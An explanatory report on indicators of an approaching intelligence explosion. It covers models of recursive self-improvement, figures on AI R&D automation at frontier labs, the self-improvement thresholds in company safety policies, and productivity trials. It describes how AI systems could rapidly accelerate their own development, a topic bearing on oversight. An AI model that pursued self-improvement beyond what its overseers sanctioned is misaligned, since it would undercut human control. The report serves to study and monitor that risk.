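# Leading indicators and warning signs of an approaching intelligence explosion

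## The feedback loop and the signs it would leave

An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so effectively that progress keeps speeding up. Researchers watch many quantities, from AI systems' scores on research tasks to AI companies' revenue, because no single measurement would show that an explosion had started. Leading indicators change before the event of interest, and lagging indicators change after it.

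The statistician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine that far surpassed people at every intellectual activity would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion".

Good's machine had to outdo everyone at everything before the process began. In the version that researchers now debate, the process starts earlier, when AI systems do part of the work of AI research. That work raises algorithmic efficiency, meaning that a model needs less computation to reach a given level of performance. A developer can put the saved computation into a more capable model, which can then do more of the research. This cycle is called recursive self-improvement.

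Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines the case in which the supply of chips stays fixed and better software alone drives the cycle. Routine improvements that feed back into research could be enough, without a sudden leap in ability. Diminishing returns slow the cycle, because researchers find the easiest improvements first and later ones take more effort. Whether the cycle sustains itself or fades depends on which effect is stronger.

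Efficiency gains don't automatically make models more capable either. Developers sometimes use them to lower prices instead, and Forethought describes OpenAI's move from GPT-3.5 to GPT-3.5 Turbo as mostly an example of this. Other advances, such as training a model on people's ratings of its answers, seem to add new abilities more than they improve efficiency.

### Four quantities

AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do some or all of the work of AI research and development. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. If AI systems take over 60 hours of a 100-hour project, they have automated 60 per cent of it. Even if they did their share instantly, the other 40 hours would remain, so the project would go at most 2.5 times as fast. People may also spend some of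 the freed time checking the AI systems' output.

Effective compute is training computation multiplied by the gains in algorithmic efficiency since a reference date. In a model of AI progress from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, one unit of computation with 2025 software might be worth ten units with 2020 software. A developer that also used five times as many units as in 2020 would have 50 times as much effective compute.

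Researcher uplift is the factor by which AI tools multiply a human researcher's output per unit of time. With an uplift of 3, a researcher finishes in one week what used to take three. Kwa (2026), of the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, distinguishes serial uplift, which is like having every researcher work several times faster, from parallel uplift, which is like having several times as many researchers. A tenfold serial uplift is worth more than a tenfold parallel uplift because ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

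The progress multiplier is the current rate of AI progress divided by its rate before AI contributed much to research. If the best models used to gain 10 points a year on some index and now gain 20, the multiplier is 2. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025) uses a stricter definition. It holds computing power roughly fixed and compares a project that uses AI in its research with the same project forbidden to do so. If the project without AI needs five weeks to match one week of the project with it, the multiplier is 5. Anyone with a long enough record can calculate the historical ratio, but it includes the effects of every other change since the baseline, such as larger budgets and more chips. The stricter version isolates the effect of AI, but it requires an estimate of how fast the same project would progress without AI, which nobody can observe.

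### Growth, jump and acceleration

Steep curves can follow three different patterns, though people often describe any steep curve as a sign of an explosion. A quantity recorded once a year for six years shows how the patterns differ.

| Pattern | Yearly values | Growth factor from year to year |
|---|---|---|
| Steady exponential growth | 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 |
| One-off jump | 1, 2, 4, 12, 24, 48 | 2, 2, 3, 2, 2 |
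| Growth whose rate keeps rising | 1, 2, 4, 12, 48, 240 | 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 |

On a chart with a logarithmic scale, steady exponential growth is a straight line. A jump lifts the line, which then continues at its old slope. Only growth with a rising rate keeps curving upward, as it would in an intelligence explosion. The jump and the accelerating series are identical up to the fourth value, so an observer in the fourth year cannot tell them apart from the numbers alone. The same four values could also begin a series that continues to 36 and 108, in which growth speeds up once and then stays at the faster rate because it does not feed on itself. Statisticians call such a lasting change of slope a structural break.

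Exponentially growing human effort can produce steady exponential growth, however fast, without help from AI. Forethought cites an estimate that the training efficiency of language models doubled about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, when people did nearly all the research. In a simplified Open Philanthropy model that leaves out AI's contribution, human investment raises the effective compute of the largest training run about fivefold a year at first, then about 2.5 times a year once developers can no longer claim a growing share of the world's AI chips. In both cases, more money, chips and people offset the rising difficulty of finding new ideas, so growth follows a straight line on the logarithmic chart.

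Rapid growth is easily mistaken for acceleration. *When AI builds itself*, published by Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, reports that in March 2024 its models could complete software tasks that take a person about four minutes. A year later the figure was an hour and a half, and a year after that it was 12 hours. Task length therefore grew roughly 22-fold in the first year and 8-fold in the second, though three models are far too few to establish a slowdown. Anthropic does report acceleration across AI models, with task length recently doubling every four months, compared with every seven months in an earlier period.

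A curve can also bend upward for reasons other than the feedback loop. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, mentions that many people expect task length to eventually grow faster than exponentially, because a model with the planning and error-correction skills for tasks of several weeks should also manage tasks of several months. If they are right, the task-length curve could bend upward even while people still did all the research.

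### Following the loop

Signs could appear first in how AI models perform on research tasks under test conditions. Each time Anthropic releases a model, it gives the model code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speed-up in May 2025 and Claude Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026, and that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Chan and colleagues class such results as a leading indicator of AI's potential to do research. They add that scores can show that automation is getting closer but not how far off it still is. Much real research lacks the fixed goal and clear score of a test.

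Another sign is AI use inside companies. As of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025, and engineers merged about eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic thinks the eightfold figure overstates the gain in productivity. One reason is that when work takes less effort, people may do more low-value tasks that were not worth doing before. METR (2026) therefore asked about value and speed separately in a survey of AI use. Chan and colleagues suggest less subjective signs, such as a shift of spending from salaries to computing power, or a longer list of actions that AI systems are allowed to take without human approval.

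If the added work is useful, algorithmic efficiency should rise. The basic measurement compares the computation needed to reach a fixed score at two dates; needing half as much a year later is a twofold improvement. Chan and colleagues argue that a large and sustained rise in efficiency would point to automated research. Company staff can see this in their own experiments. Outsiders usually have to infer it from finished models, which arrive months later because training takes time.

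Capability curves plot the performance of those finished models, measured by the task lengths above or by indices that combine many benchmarks into one score. Efficiency gains and larger training runs both raise the curves, so a steeper curve alone is not enough to tell which is responsible.

Discoveries and revenue come later still, because someone has to apply a capable model to a problem and, for revenue, pay for it. Discoveries can follow quickly when there is already a problem to work on. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview so they could secure their software, the model found more than ten thousand serious vulnerabilities, according to Anthropic. National output probably changes last. In Open Philanthropy's model, AI can "readily" automate a task if firms could make the necessary changes within a year of prioritising them,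 and many firms will take longer. On this view, AI capabilities might grow explosively while bottlenecks elsewhere in the economy delay most of the effect on output.

This is the expected order, but parts of it could reverse. For instance, revenue pays for the chips that train the next model, so a commercial boom can come before a capability gain as well as after it.

### Why the early signs prove less

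An early sign counts as evidence of an explosion only if every later step in the loop also works, and each step can shrink the effect. Kwa traces part of this chain, starting from the eightfold rise in Anthropic's code. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding, that AI helps with nothing else, and that the new code is as good as the old. In a standard economic model of production, researcher output then rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. Research also needs computing power for experiments, which faster coding does not supply. With a weight of 0.55 on labour and 0.45 on computing power, research progress speeds up by a factor of 2.8 to the power 0.55, or about 1.8.

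The last step is from research progress to capability. Suppose better software and bigger training runs each supplied half the growth in effective compute. If software now improves 1.8 times as fast and training runs grow at their old pace, effective compute grows only about 1.4 times as fast as before. An eightfold change at one stage has become a 40 per cent change two or three stages later. The inputs are debatable. Kwa notes that AI may write wordier code, which would lower the estimate, and that it may help with more than coding, which would raise it. A METR colleague objected to drawing so much from a single metric. The effect would still shrink between stages if the exact weights were different.

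The same reasoning in reverse shows that a confirmed speedup at a late stage implies a great deal about the stages before it. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) works backwards from a doubling in the pace of overall capability progress. If AI were responsible for the doubling, software would have to improve about two to three times as fast as before, and researchers' labour would have to be four to nine times as productive. After several months at the faster pace, the productivity figure might be nearer ten, because the easy ideas run out sooner. An eightfold rise in code, by contrast, does not establish how much the later stages have sped up.

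The drawback of waiting for conclusive signs is that the process they confirm is already under way. Full automation of research would be an especially late sign. METR (2026), reviewing a risk report by Anthropic, objected that the company's argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before AI automates research completely.

### Two questions behind every indicator

Each indicator is evidence about whether progress is speeding up, whether AI is the cause, or both. Progress can also speed up for other reasons. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four capability measures and traces it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. A new kind of model can make capabilities improve faster even if people invented it without AI's help. AI could also take over a large share of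 research while progress continues at its old pace, if its help only offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

Late indicators are better evidence of whether progress is speeding up than of why, because more causes have had time to contribute. A company's internal usage data show that AI is being used in research but give little indication of what that work achieves. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that METR used Anthropic's internal data in the autumn of 2026 to examine both whether progress was speeding up and why. METR concluded that the pace of progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts the speed-up but disputes its cause, attributing much of the acceleration to additional computing power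 for experiments.

As Cotra describes it, Anthropic's safety policy sets two conditions for "dramatic acceleration." Capabilities must advance at twice their fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and the automation of research, rather than growth in computing power or other inputs, must plausibly explain the difference.

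## When AI improvement becomes self-sustaining

Economists describe the contest between feedback and diminishing returns with a short equation. Let S be the efficiency of AI software and R the research input, meaning the labour and other resources that go into improving it. Software efficiency then grows at the rate

g = θ · R^λ · S^(−β)

The constant θ sets the overall pace. The exponent λ describes how much extra input helps. Doubling the input doubles the growth rate if λ = 1, but raises it by only about 40 per cent if λ = 0.5, because people working on the same problems at the same time partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how fast ideas become harder to find. With β = 1, each doubling of S halves the growth rate that a given input produces.

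As long as people do the research, R grows only as fast as companies hire and spend. Suppose instead that AI systems do all of it on a fixed stock of chips. When the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can do twice as much research, so R rises in step with S. With S in place of R, the equation becomes

g ∝ S^(λ−β)

The returns parameter r is λ divided by β. If r is greater than 1, better software makes software improve faster, even with no extra chips or people. If r is less than 1, each advance still helps, but the next one takes longer.

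The parameter r is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research input. Researchers can estimate it from a period when people did the research. When growth is steady, rising input exactly offsets rising difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research input.

### One value of r, two outcomes

If λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, then r = 1.2 and the exponent λ − β is 0.1, so each doubling of S raises the growth rate by about 7 per cent. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 11.2 and the tenth takes 6.4. Taken literally, the equation implies infinite efficiency after about 15 years, because the shrinking doubling times add up to a finite total. In practice, some limit that the equation leaves out would constrain growth before then.

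Limited computing power for experiments could keep progress from accelerating. Suppose research input is R = L^α · K^(1−α), where L is AI labour, K is computing power and α is labour's share. If K stays fixed, only the labour part rises with S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(αλ−β), and progress accelerates only if α times r exceeds 1. With α = 0.5, the exponent is 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2, so each doubling of S cuts the growth rate by about 13 per cent.

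| Months needed for each doubling of S (r = 1.2) | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI labour is the only input | 12.0 | 11.2 | 10.4 | 9.7 | 9.1 | 6.4 |
| Labour counts for half of the input | 12.0 | 13.8 | 15.8 | 18.2 | 20.9 | 41.8 |

The same r produces an explosion in one row and a slowdown in the other. With α at one half, progress accelerates only if r exceeds 2. The start of an explosion could also be hard to notice, since in the accelerating case the second doubling is less than a month shorter than the first.

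The value of α is uncertain and may not stay constant. If AI labour is a poor substitute for experiments, α shrinks as labour becomes abundant, and the bottleneck tightens. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate how well the two inputs substitute for each other, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, describe the findings as inconclusive. Forethought suggests that better algorithms could get around the bottleneck, because they have also reduced the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more experiments. If every doubling of efficiency also doubled the number of useful experiments, the condition would return to r > 1.

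The evidence on r is also inconclusive. Published estimates of algorithmic progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, depending on what they count. If research input triples every year, as Cunningham and colleagues assume, those estimates imply an r between about 0.4 and 2.1. Forethought settles on a doubling of efficiency about every six months and concludes that software probably improves faster than research effort grows, which means an r above 1. Cunningham and colleagues use a tripling of efficiency every year, which puts r at about the boundary value of 1.

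### Measuring the whole loop

So far the argument has assumed that research input rises in step with software efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues replace that assumption with two links that someone could measure. Progress sustains its own acceleration when

return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The term r is the return to research, and the other two are elasticities, meaning the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1 per cent change in another. If better software makes models only slightly more capable, or if more capable models add little to research, the product of the three terms falls below 1 even when r is high.

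The paper then makes rough estimates for the loop using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that Epoch AI fits to a model's results on many benchmarks. Tripling efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score. With r at 1, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point raises research effort by at least 15 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had found no clear gain from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's staff later estimated that Claude Mythos Preview made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, below the threshold.

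That result could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and a gain in people's productivity overstates the gain in total research effort, since labour is only one input. But 9 per cent is an average over more than a year, and recent models seem to add more per point than earlier ones. The threshold also depends heavily on r. If r were 2, the threshold would fall to just under 8 per cent, and the same fourfold gain would exceed it. In a note for METR, Cunningham and Whitfill call the calibration very loose and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

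Even a loop that passes the test may later fail it. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using half the computing power, and that AI is good at improving only one of them. Progress would speed up for a while, but even eliminating that process would at most double overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues call such episodes growth spurts. They cite an experiment in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their results levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run. Human labour cost roughly $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, and its returns fell much more slowly.

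The loop may also be narrow. To sustain itself, it needs models that get better at improving algorithms, a task whose results a computer can check, but they need not get better at law, medicine or running a factory. Algorithmic efficiency could therefore accelerate while most of the economy saw little change. The loop could also be broader. Revenue from better models pays for more chips, so the combined loops could accelerate progress even if software alone could not.

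People miss these distinctions because they use "recursive self-improvement" to mean different things. Cunningham and Whitfill found that some writers apply it to any feedback from AI to AI research, others require growth faster than exponential, and others require full autonomy. An announcement that recursive self-improvement has begun could mean any of the three, and only faster-than-exponential growth implies that the condition holds.

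### A property of the research system

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, a paper from September, derives a closely related threshold by asking what happens to a small improvement. It makes the next round of research more productive, but it also uses up an idea, which makes further progress harder. Burtsev defines a reproduction number,

R_AI = χa / σ

Here a is the potential gain in research productivity from a small step in capability, χ is the fraction of that gain that reaches the next model after testing, review and training, and σ is the productivity lost because the remaining problems are harder. Improvements grow from one development cycle to the next when R_AI is above 1 and die away when it is below 1, much as a nuclear chain reaction grows when each fission sets off more than one other. In the simple model above, R_AI is r, or α times r with the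 compute bottleneck included.

Burtsev's main claim is that the boundary depends on the whole research system, including its people, chips and procedures, rather than on a particular level of intelligence. Two companies using the same model could be on opposite sides of it. In this example, a step in capability makes research at both companies 10 per cent more productive, while harder problems take away 5 per cent. One company tests and adopts good ideas quickly, so 60 per cent of the gain reaches its next model. That is a 6 per cent gain against a 5 per cent loss, which gives a reproduction number of 6/5, or 1.2. The other has a backlog of unreviewed work, so only 40 per cent of the gain gets through and its number is 0.8. Only the first company is past the boundary, but the second could cross it by clearing its backlog, without any change in the model.

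More money or staff would make both companies faster without changing either number, at least in the simplest version of the model. The speed of progress alone therefore doesn't show whether AI improvement has become self-sustaining. A company far below the boundary can advance quickly by spending heavily, and one that has just crossed it may look no different from before.

The delay between an improvement and its use in the next round of research also limits the speed of amplification. Burtsev assumes this delay is half a year. With a reproduction number of 1.2, a small lead would then take about 1.9 years to double, no matter how many researchers and chips the company added. The company could speed up the doubling only by shortening the delay or raising the reproduction number.

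As the ideas within one approach to AI run out, σ rises and the reproduction number falls back below 1, so an explosion can end without anyone stopping it, though a new approach could start another. Two laboratories can also cross the threshold together when neither would alone. Suppose each has an internal reproduction number of 0.8 and passes on improvements worth another 0.3 to the other through publications, staff who change jobs or shared tools. Together they reach 1.1, but someone who inspected only one of them would conclude that it was safely below the threshold.

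All this is theoretical. Burtsev notes that no direct estimates of a, χ or σ exist, and chose the values in the paper's scenarios to show different kinds of behaviour. Still, one scenario shows that the boundary is not all that matters, because feedback can bring powerful systems sooner without ever becoming self-sustaining. In that scenario, the reproduction number stays below 1 throughout, yet AI reaches broad human-level competence after 21 years instead of 24.

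### Capability thresholds

Because the strength of the loop is hard to measure, researchers and companies mostly track milestones in what AI can do. Automated coding is the earliest of these. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), separates engineering tasks from scientific ones. Engineering tasks include implementing experiments and fixing bugs, while scientific tasks include forming hypotheses and deciding which ideas deserve computing power. A company could automate all its coding and still have to wait for people to make those scientific decisions.

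Parity with human researchers covers both kinds of task. Cunningham and colleagues define it as the point at which AI can, on its own, make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. The cost condition matters because a system that matches a leading scientist but costs a hundred times as much adds little to research input. AI could reach parity without the company replacing anyone, since regulation or slow adoption could keep people in their jobs.

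Forethought's analysis uses full automation as its milestone, meaning AI systems that can replace any research worker who could do the job remotely. Forethought expects that, soon after such systems exist, companies could run many more of them than there are leading human researchers, which would make progress much faster. But a large one-time increase in research input produces a jump in progress, and whether acceleration continues after that depends on r and on bottlenecks. Under the equations above, full automation is not enough for an explosion, and acceleration could begin before it. I. J. Good, by contrast, thought an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

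Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary safety framework, combines a milestone with a measure of speed. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, Anthropic counts its threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration", described earlier as a doubling of the pace of progress that automation plausibly explains. For the acceleration test, the policy measures the earlier pace over at least three model generations and requires that continuing the new trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration. That last requirement is the closest the policy comes to the growth condition.

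The doubling is more demanding than it sounds. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling that progress means fitting two years' worth into one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still grew only threefold, efficiency would have to improve 27-fold. An earlier version of the policy referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. Anthropic (2026) ruled out that reading in April. The threshold applies to progress that the company either observes or expects. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that Anthropic relied on expected progress when it declared the threshold met in November.

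OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a "Critical" level, at which the company requires safeguards during a model's development as well as before release. A model reaches this level for self-improvement if it meets either a leading or a lagging indicator. The leading indicator is a research agent better than human scientists. The lagging indicator is a model that produces a full generation's improvement five times as fast as before, for several months. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

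The two speed tests differ widely. Six months at OpenAI's fivefold pace would amount to two and a half years of ordinary progress, so the lagging indicator would confirm an explosion only after much of it had happened. An online critique, *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, also objects that OpenAI defines neither a "generational" improvement nor "several months", and that the company judges for itself whether it has crossed the line. The critique proposes a halt once models can complete tasks that take people two months, with an independent body deciding when that has happened. That rule would be easier to check, but like every capability milestone, it measures the model, while the boundary, as Burtsev's argument shows, depends on the whole system around it.

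### Four pictures of automated research

Participants in the CSET workshop often misunderstood one another because they imagined automation differently. Toner and colleagues describe four ways it might go.

- **Explosion.** AI speeds up research slightly at first, by perhaps 20 per cent, and then takes over more and more of the work. The boost grows to tenfold, a hundredfold and a thousandfold, and faster progress soon clears whatever bottlenecks remain.
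- **Fizzle.** AI takes over more and more of the work here too, but research yields too little for its inputs to keep improvements compounding. Capabilities level off fairly early.
- **Amdahl's law.** This rule from computer science holds that speeding up one part of a system helps less and less as the other parts come to dominate. AI writes the code and runs the experiments, but people still devise research programmes or operate data centres, and they limit the overall pace.
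- **Expanding pie.** People keep finding that further progress needs some new kind of contribution that AI cannot yet make. Progress may be very fast, but people remain central to it.

The growth condition explains most of the differences between these scenarios. An explosion needs a high r and no lasting bottleneck, a low r leads to a fizzle, and Amdahl's law applies when AI remains unable to do part of the work. The expanding pie fits the equation less well because the list of tasks keeps changing.

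The early data would look much the same in all four pictures. Suppose AI automates 20 per cent of research tasks in one year, 40 per cent by the next and 60 per cent by the year after, and that automated tasks take no time. Research then goes 1.25, 1.67 and 2.5 times as fast. These growing gains could be the start of an explosion, but if AI cannot do the remaining 40 per cent of tasks, the speed-up stops at 2.5. The first three years' figures would be the same in either case. A fizzle could begin the same way, since ideas may not run short until later, and so could an expanding pie, if the new tasks for people have yet to appear.

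More data may not resolve the disagreement, because each side can explain away results that seem to favour the other. At the time of the workshop, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict a rapid catch-up. A rising share of automated tasks is just as ambiguous. It may mean that the remaining tasks will be automated sooner, or that AI has automated the ones that are easiest to specify and check.

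Some observations would still help distinguish the pictures. If people whose tasks AI has taken over keep moving to new kinds of work that AI cannot do, that favours the expanding pie. Toner and colleagues also suggest measuring how long AI takes to progress from engineering to running experiments, then to proposing ideas, and finally to setting a research strategy. Steady progress would count against a fixed barrier of the Amdahl kind. However, they warn that little evidence about the most advanced stages may appear until shortly before full automation.

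## AI's share of research work and the speed-up it gives

AI companies publish figures on how much of their own work AI does, the most familiar being the share of code it writes. Anthropic's figure of more than 80 per cent in May 2026 counts the lines in its merged production code that it could trace to Claude. This figure is cautious, because Anthropic cannot trace all of Claude's lines and other automatic tools wrote some of the rest. The company's leaders have also estimated 90 per cent or more, which includes scripts and experimental code. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, put his company's share at roughly 80 per cent, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026).

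AI's share of the code doesn't by itself show how much more a company gets done. An 80 per cent share could mean that engineers still write 100 lines a day, as they did before, and AI adds 400, so output has grown fivefold. It could also mean that engineers now write 20 lines and AI writes the other 80, so output hasn't grown, though the engineers have gained time for other work. Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, guessed that engineers' productivity would less than double even if AI wrote 90 per cent of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce large amounts of code with very little value.

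Anthropic's other figure, eight times as much merged code per engineer, does measure output. The amount was flat from 2021 to 2024 and then rose. Kwa puts it at 2.5 times the earlier level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. This is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, so a few very heavy users could account for much of the rise. It also counts every line equally, whether the line belongs to a training system or an unneeded dashboard.

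Some of the extra code does useful work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic did not save four years of labour, because without Claude it would not have given anyone the job. Epoch AI makes a similar point about the public code for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The time engineers would have needed to write that code by hand is an upper limit on the time they saved, since without AI they would have built less or built something else.

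OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that in mid-August, agents in its research organisation worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour. Before June, the agents worked fewer total hours than people did. The median researcher used more than $600 of computation a day, at the prices customers pay. OpenAI found that median use among research staff, measured by the amount of text the models produced, was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025. These figures measure use, so an agent that works all night without finding anything adds as much to them as one that finds an improvement.

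OpenAI's evidence on results is more mixed. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had more computing power. Agents succeeded more often at the tasks researchers gave them, but people still stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning remained a tiny part of what agents produced.

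Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduces a measure that covers research as well as code. Claude "led" about 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February, according to IT之家's Chinese-language report *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). "Led" means that Claude can do most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervises. Claude was at least a collaborator in more than 90 per cent of the work, but did none of it fully autonomously. Anthropic based the measure on about 15,000 tasks from its internal records. Claude investigated how the company carried them out, and a separate Claude model assigned the ratings, so the measure depends on Claude's judgement of its own part in the work.

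### Choosing the next experiment

Research taste is the ability to choose good problems and experiments, and to draw the right conclusions from them. Anthropic tested part of it with 129 moments when a researcher was about to take a wrong turn, taken from real work sessions in early 2026. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The best model of November 2025 won 51 per cent of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

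Anthropic deliberately chose moments when the researcher's decision was poor, so those percentages don't measure how often the models would beat researchers in general. At 127 other moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. The rise between models is more informative than either percentage, but it is only moderate evidence of improvement, because with 129 cases each percentage has a margin of error of about eight points.

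Anthropic has also let agents run a whole research project, on whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The score was the fraction of a performance gap that a method closed. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap in about a week, while the agents closed 97 per cent in 800 hours of combined running time, at a cost of about $18,000. The agents designed all their own experiments, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result did not carry over cleanly to full-scale models.

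For work that is harder to score, Anthropic collected experts' preferences on 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals. Other researchers agree with those preferences only about 77 per cent of the time, which limits how much we can conclude from a high score. The experts could also be wrong about which proposal would work.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) avoids that problem by scoring choices on their actual results. The benchmark's eight research tasks cover subjects such as selecting training data and making models resist hostile prompts. The researcher, human or AI, describes an experiment in words. A coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, then writes the code, runs it and reports back, and the researcher designs the next experiment. Since every researcher uses the same coding agent, differences in the results should come mainly from how they choose and interpret experiments. Each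 attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100, a common AI chip.

Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, many from leading AI companies and universities, and measured how much computing a model needed to match the best human attempt at each task. If an expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the model reached in 20, the model's compute multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest multiplier of the 20 models, at 2.3. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so it is fairly certain that the model leads, but uncertain by how much. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's.

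The best models' multiplier doubled about every 14 months between 2023 and December 2025, and about every 3 months after that, with an interval of 1.7 to 5 months. But the models' final scores in the same attempts, measured relative to the experts' and ignoring computing time, show no acceleration. They have doubled every 14.6 months throughout.

Both trends can be real, because progress within an attempt usually slows towards the end. Suppose an expert reaches 95 per cent of the final score in 20 hours and needs another 20 for the rest. A model whose score is about 5 per cent higher at every point would match the expert's final score in 20 hours, giving it a multiplier of 2. A small gain in quality can therefore save a lot of computing. That saving matters a great deal if computing power for experiments is the bottleneck in research, but it doesn't show that models can find results far beyond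 people's reach.

Jaffe and Sherburn also looked for original ideas, but found no component missing from the published literature in any of the 540 solutions that models submitted. The experts' solutions contained no new components either. Of these, 72 per cent combined known methods, 20 per cent tuned a known recipe and 8 per cent modified an existing component. On tasks of this size, good research seems to consist mostly of combining known ideas skilfully, so the benchmark gives little evidence about whether AI could supply the rarer ideas that lead to new approaches.

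The tasks are also better defined than most research. Each can be scored clearly and quickly, and someone else has already chosen the problem. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method in four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few for a statistically significant result, and the experts were not tested on the harder version. Models were also weak at ruling out chance. The strongest experts measured how much results varied by chance and ignored gains smaller than that, whereas Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a gain was real.

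If the three-month trend held in full-scale research, it would change estimates of whether AI improvement can sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues found that it falls short of their threshold for doing so, but they left out research taste. Jaffe and Sherburn calculate that including taste would make improvement self-sustaining under most of the parameter values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. This result requires AI to direct every experiment and no research money to go to people. If a third of spending still went to human researchers, improvement would sustain itself only under the more favourable half of those values, and under none of them once experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. Jaffe and Sherburn call these calculations naive extrapolations.

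### Trials and surveys of productivity

AI can speed up research without being able to do it alone. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues this by listing tasks AI can help with, such as turning rough instructions into code, fixing failed runs and spotting odd results. This help shortens the time between a researcher's idea and its result. Measuring the speed-up requires comparing people who use AI with people who don't.

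METR ran a randomised trial in 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI (confidence interval 2 to 39 per cent). The developers thought AI had made them about 20 per cent faster. The trial used the tools of February to June 2025, so its estimate of AI's effect on speed is out of date. Its finding that people can misjudge even the direction of the effect still matters, because most later evidence relies on people's own estimates.

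METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, the ten developers who returned from the first trial took 18 per cent less time, and the 47 new ones took 4 per cent less. Both confidence intervals include zero. By February 2026 METR had concluded that the data were unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30 to 50 per cent of participants held back tasks they did not want to do without it.

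Those were probably the tasks on which AI helped most. One developer described avoiding jobs that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Suppose a developer has one such job and nine others that each take ten hours by hand and nine with AI. AI saves about 25 per cent of the time across all ten, but if the developer withholds the first job, the trial shows a saving of only 10 per cent.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably put off more people. Some developers ran several agents at once and could not say how long each task had taken. METR thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by early 2026, and by more than the trial measured, but the data are very weak evidence of how much. The selection problem will get worse as AI improves, because the trial requires people to give up a tool they value more and more.

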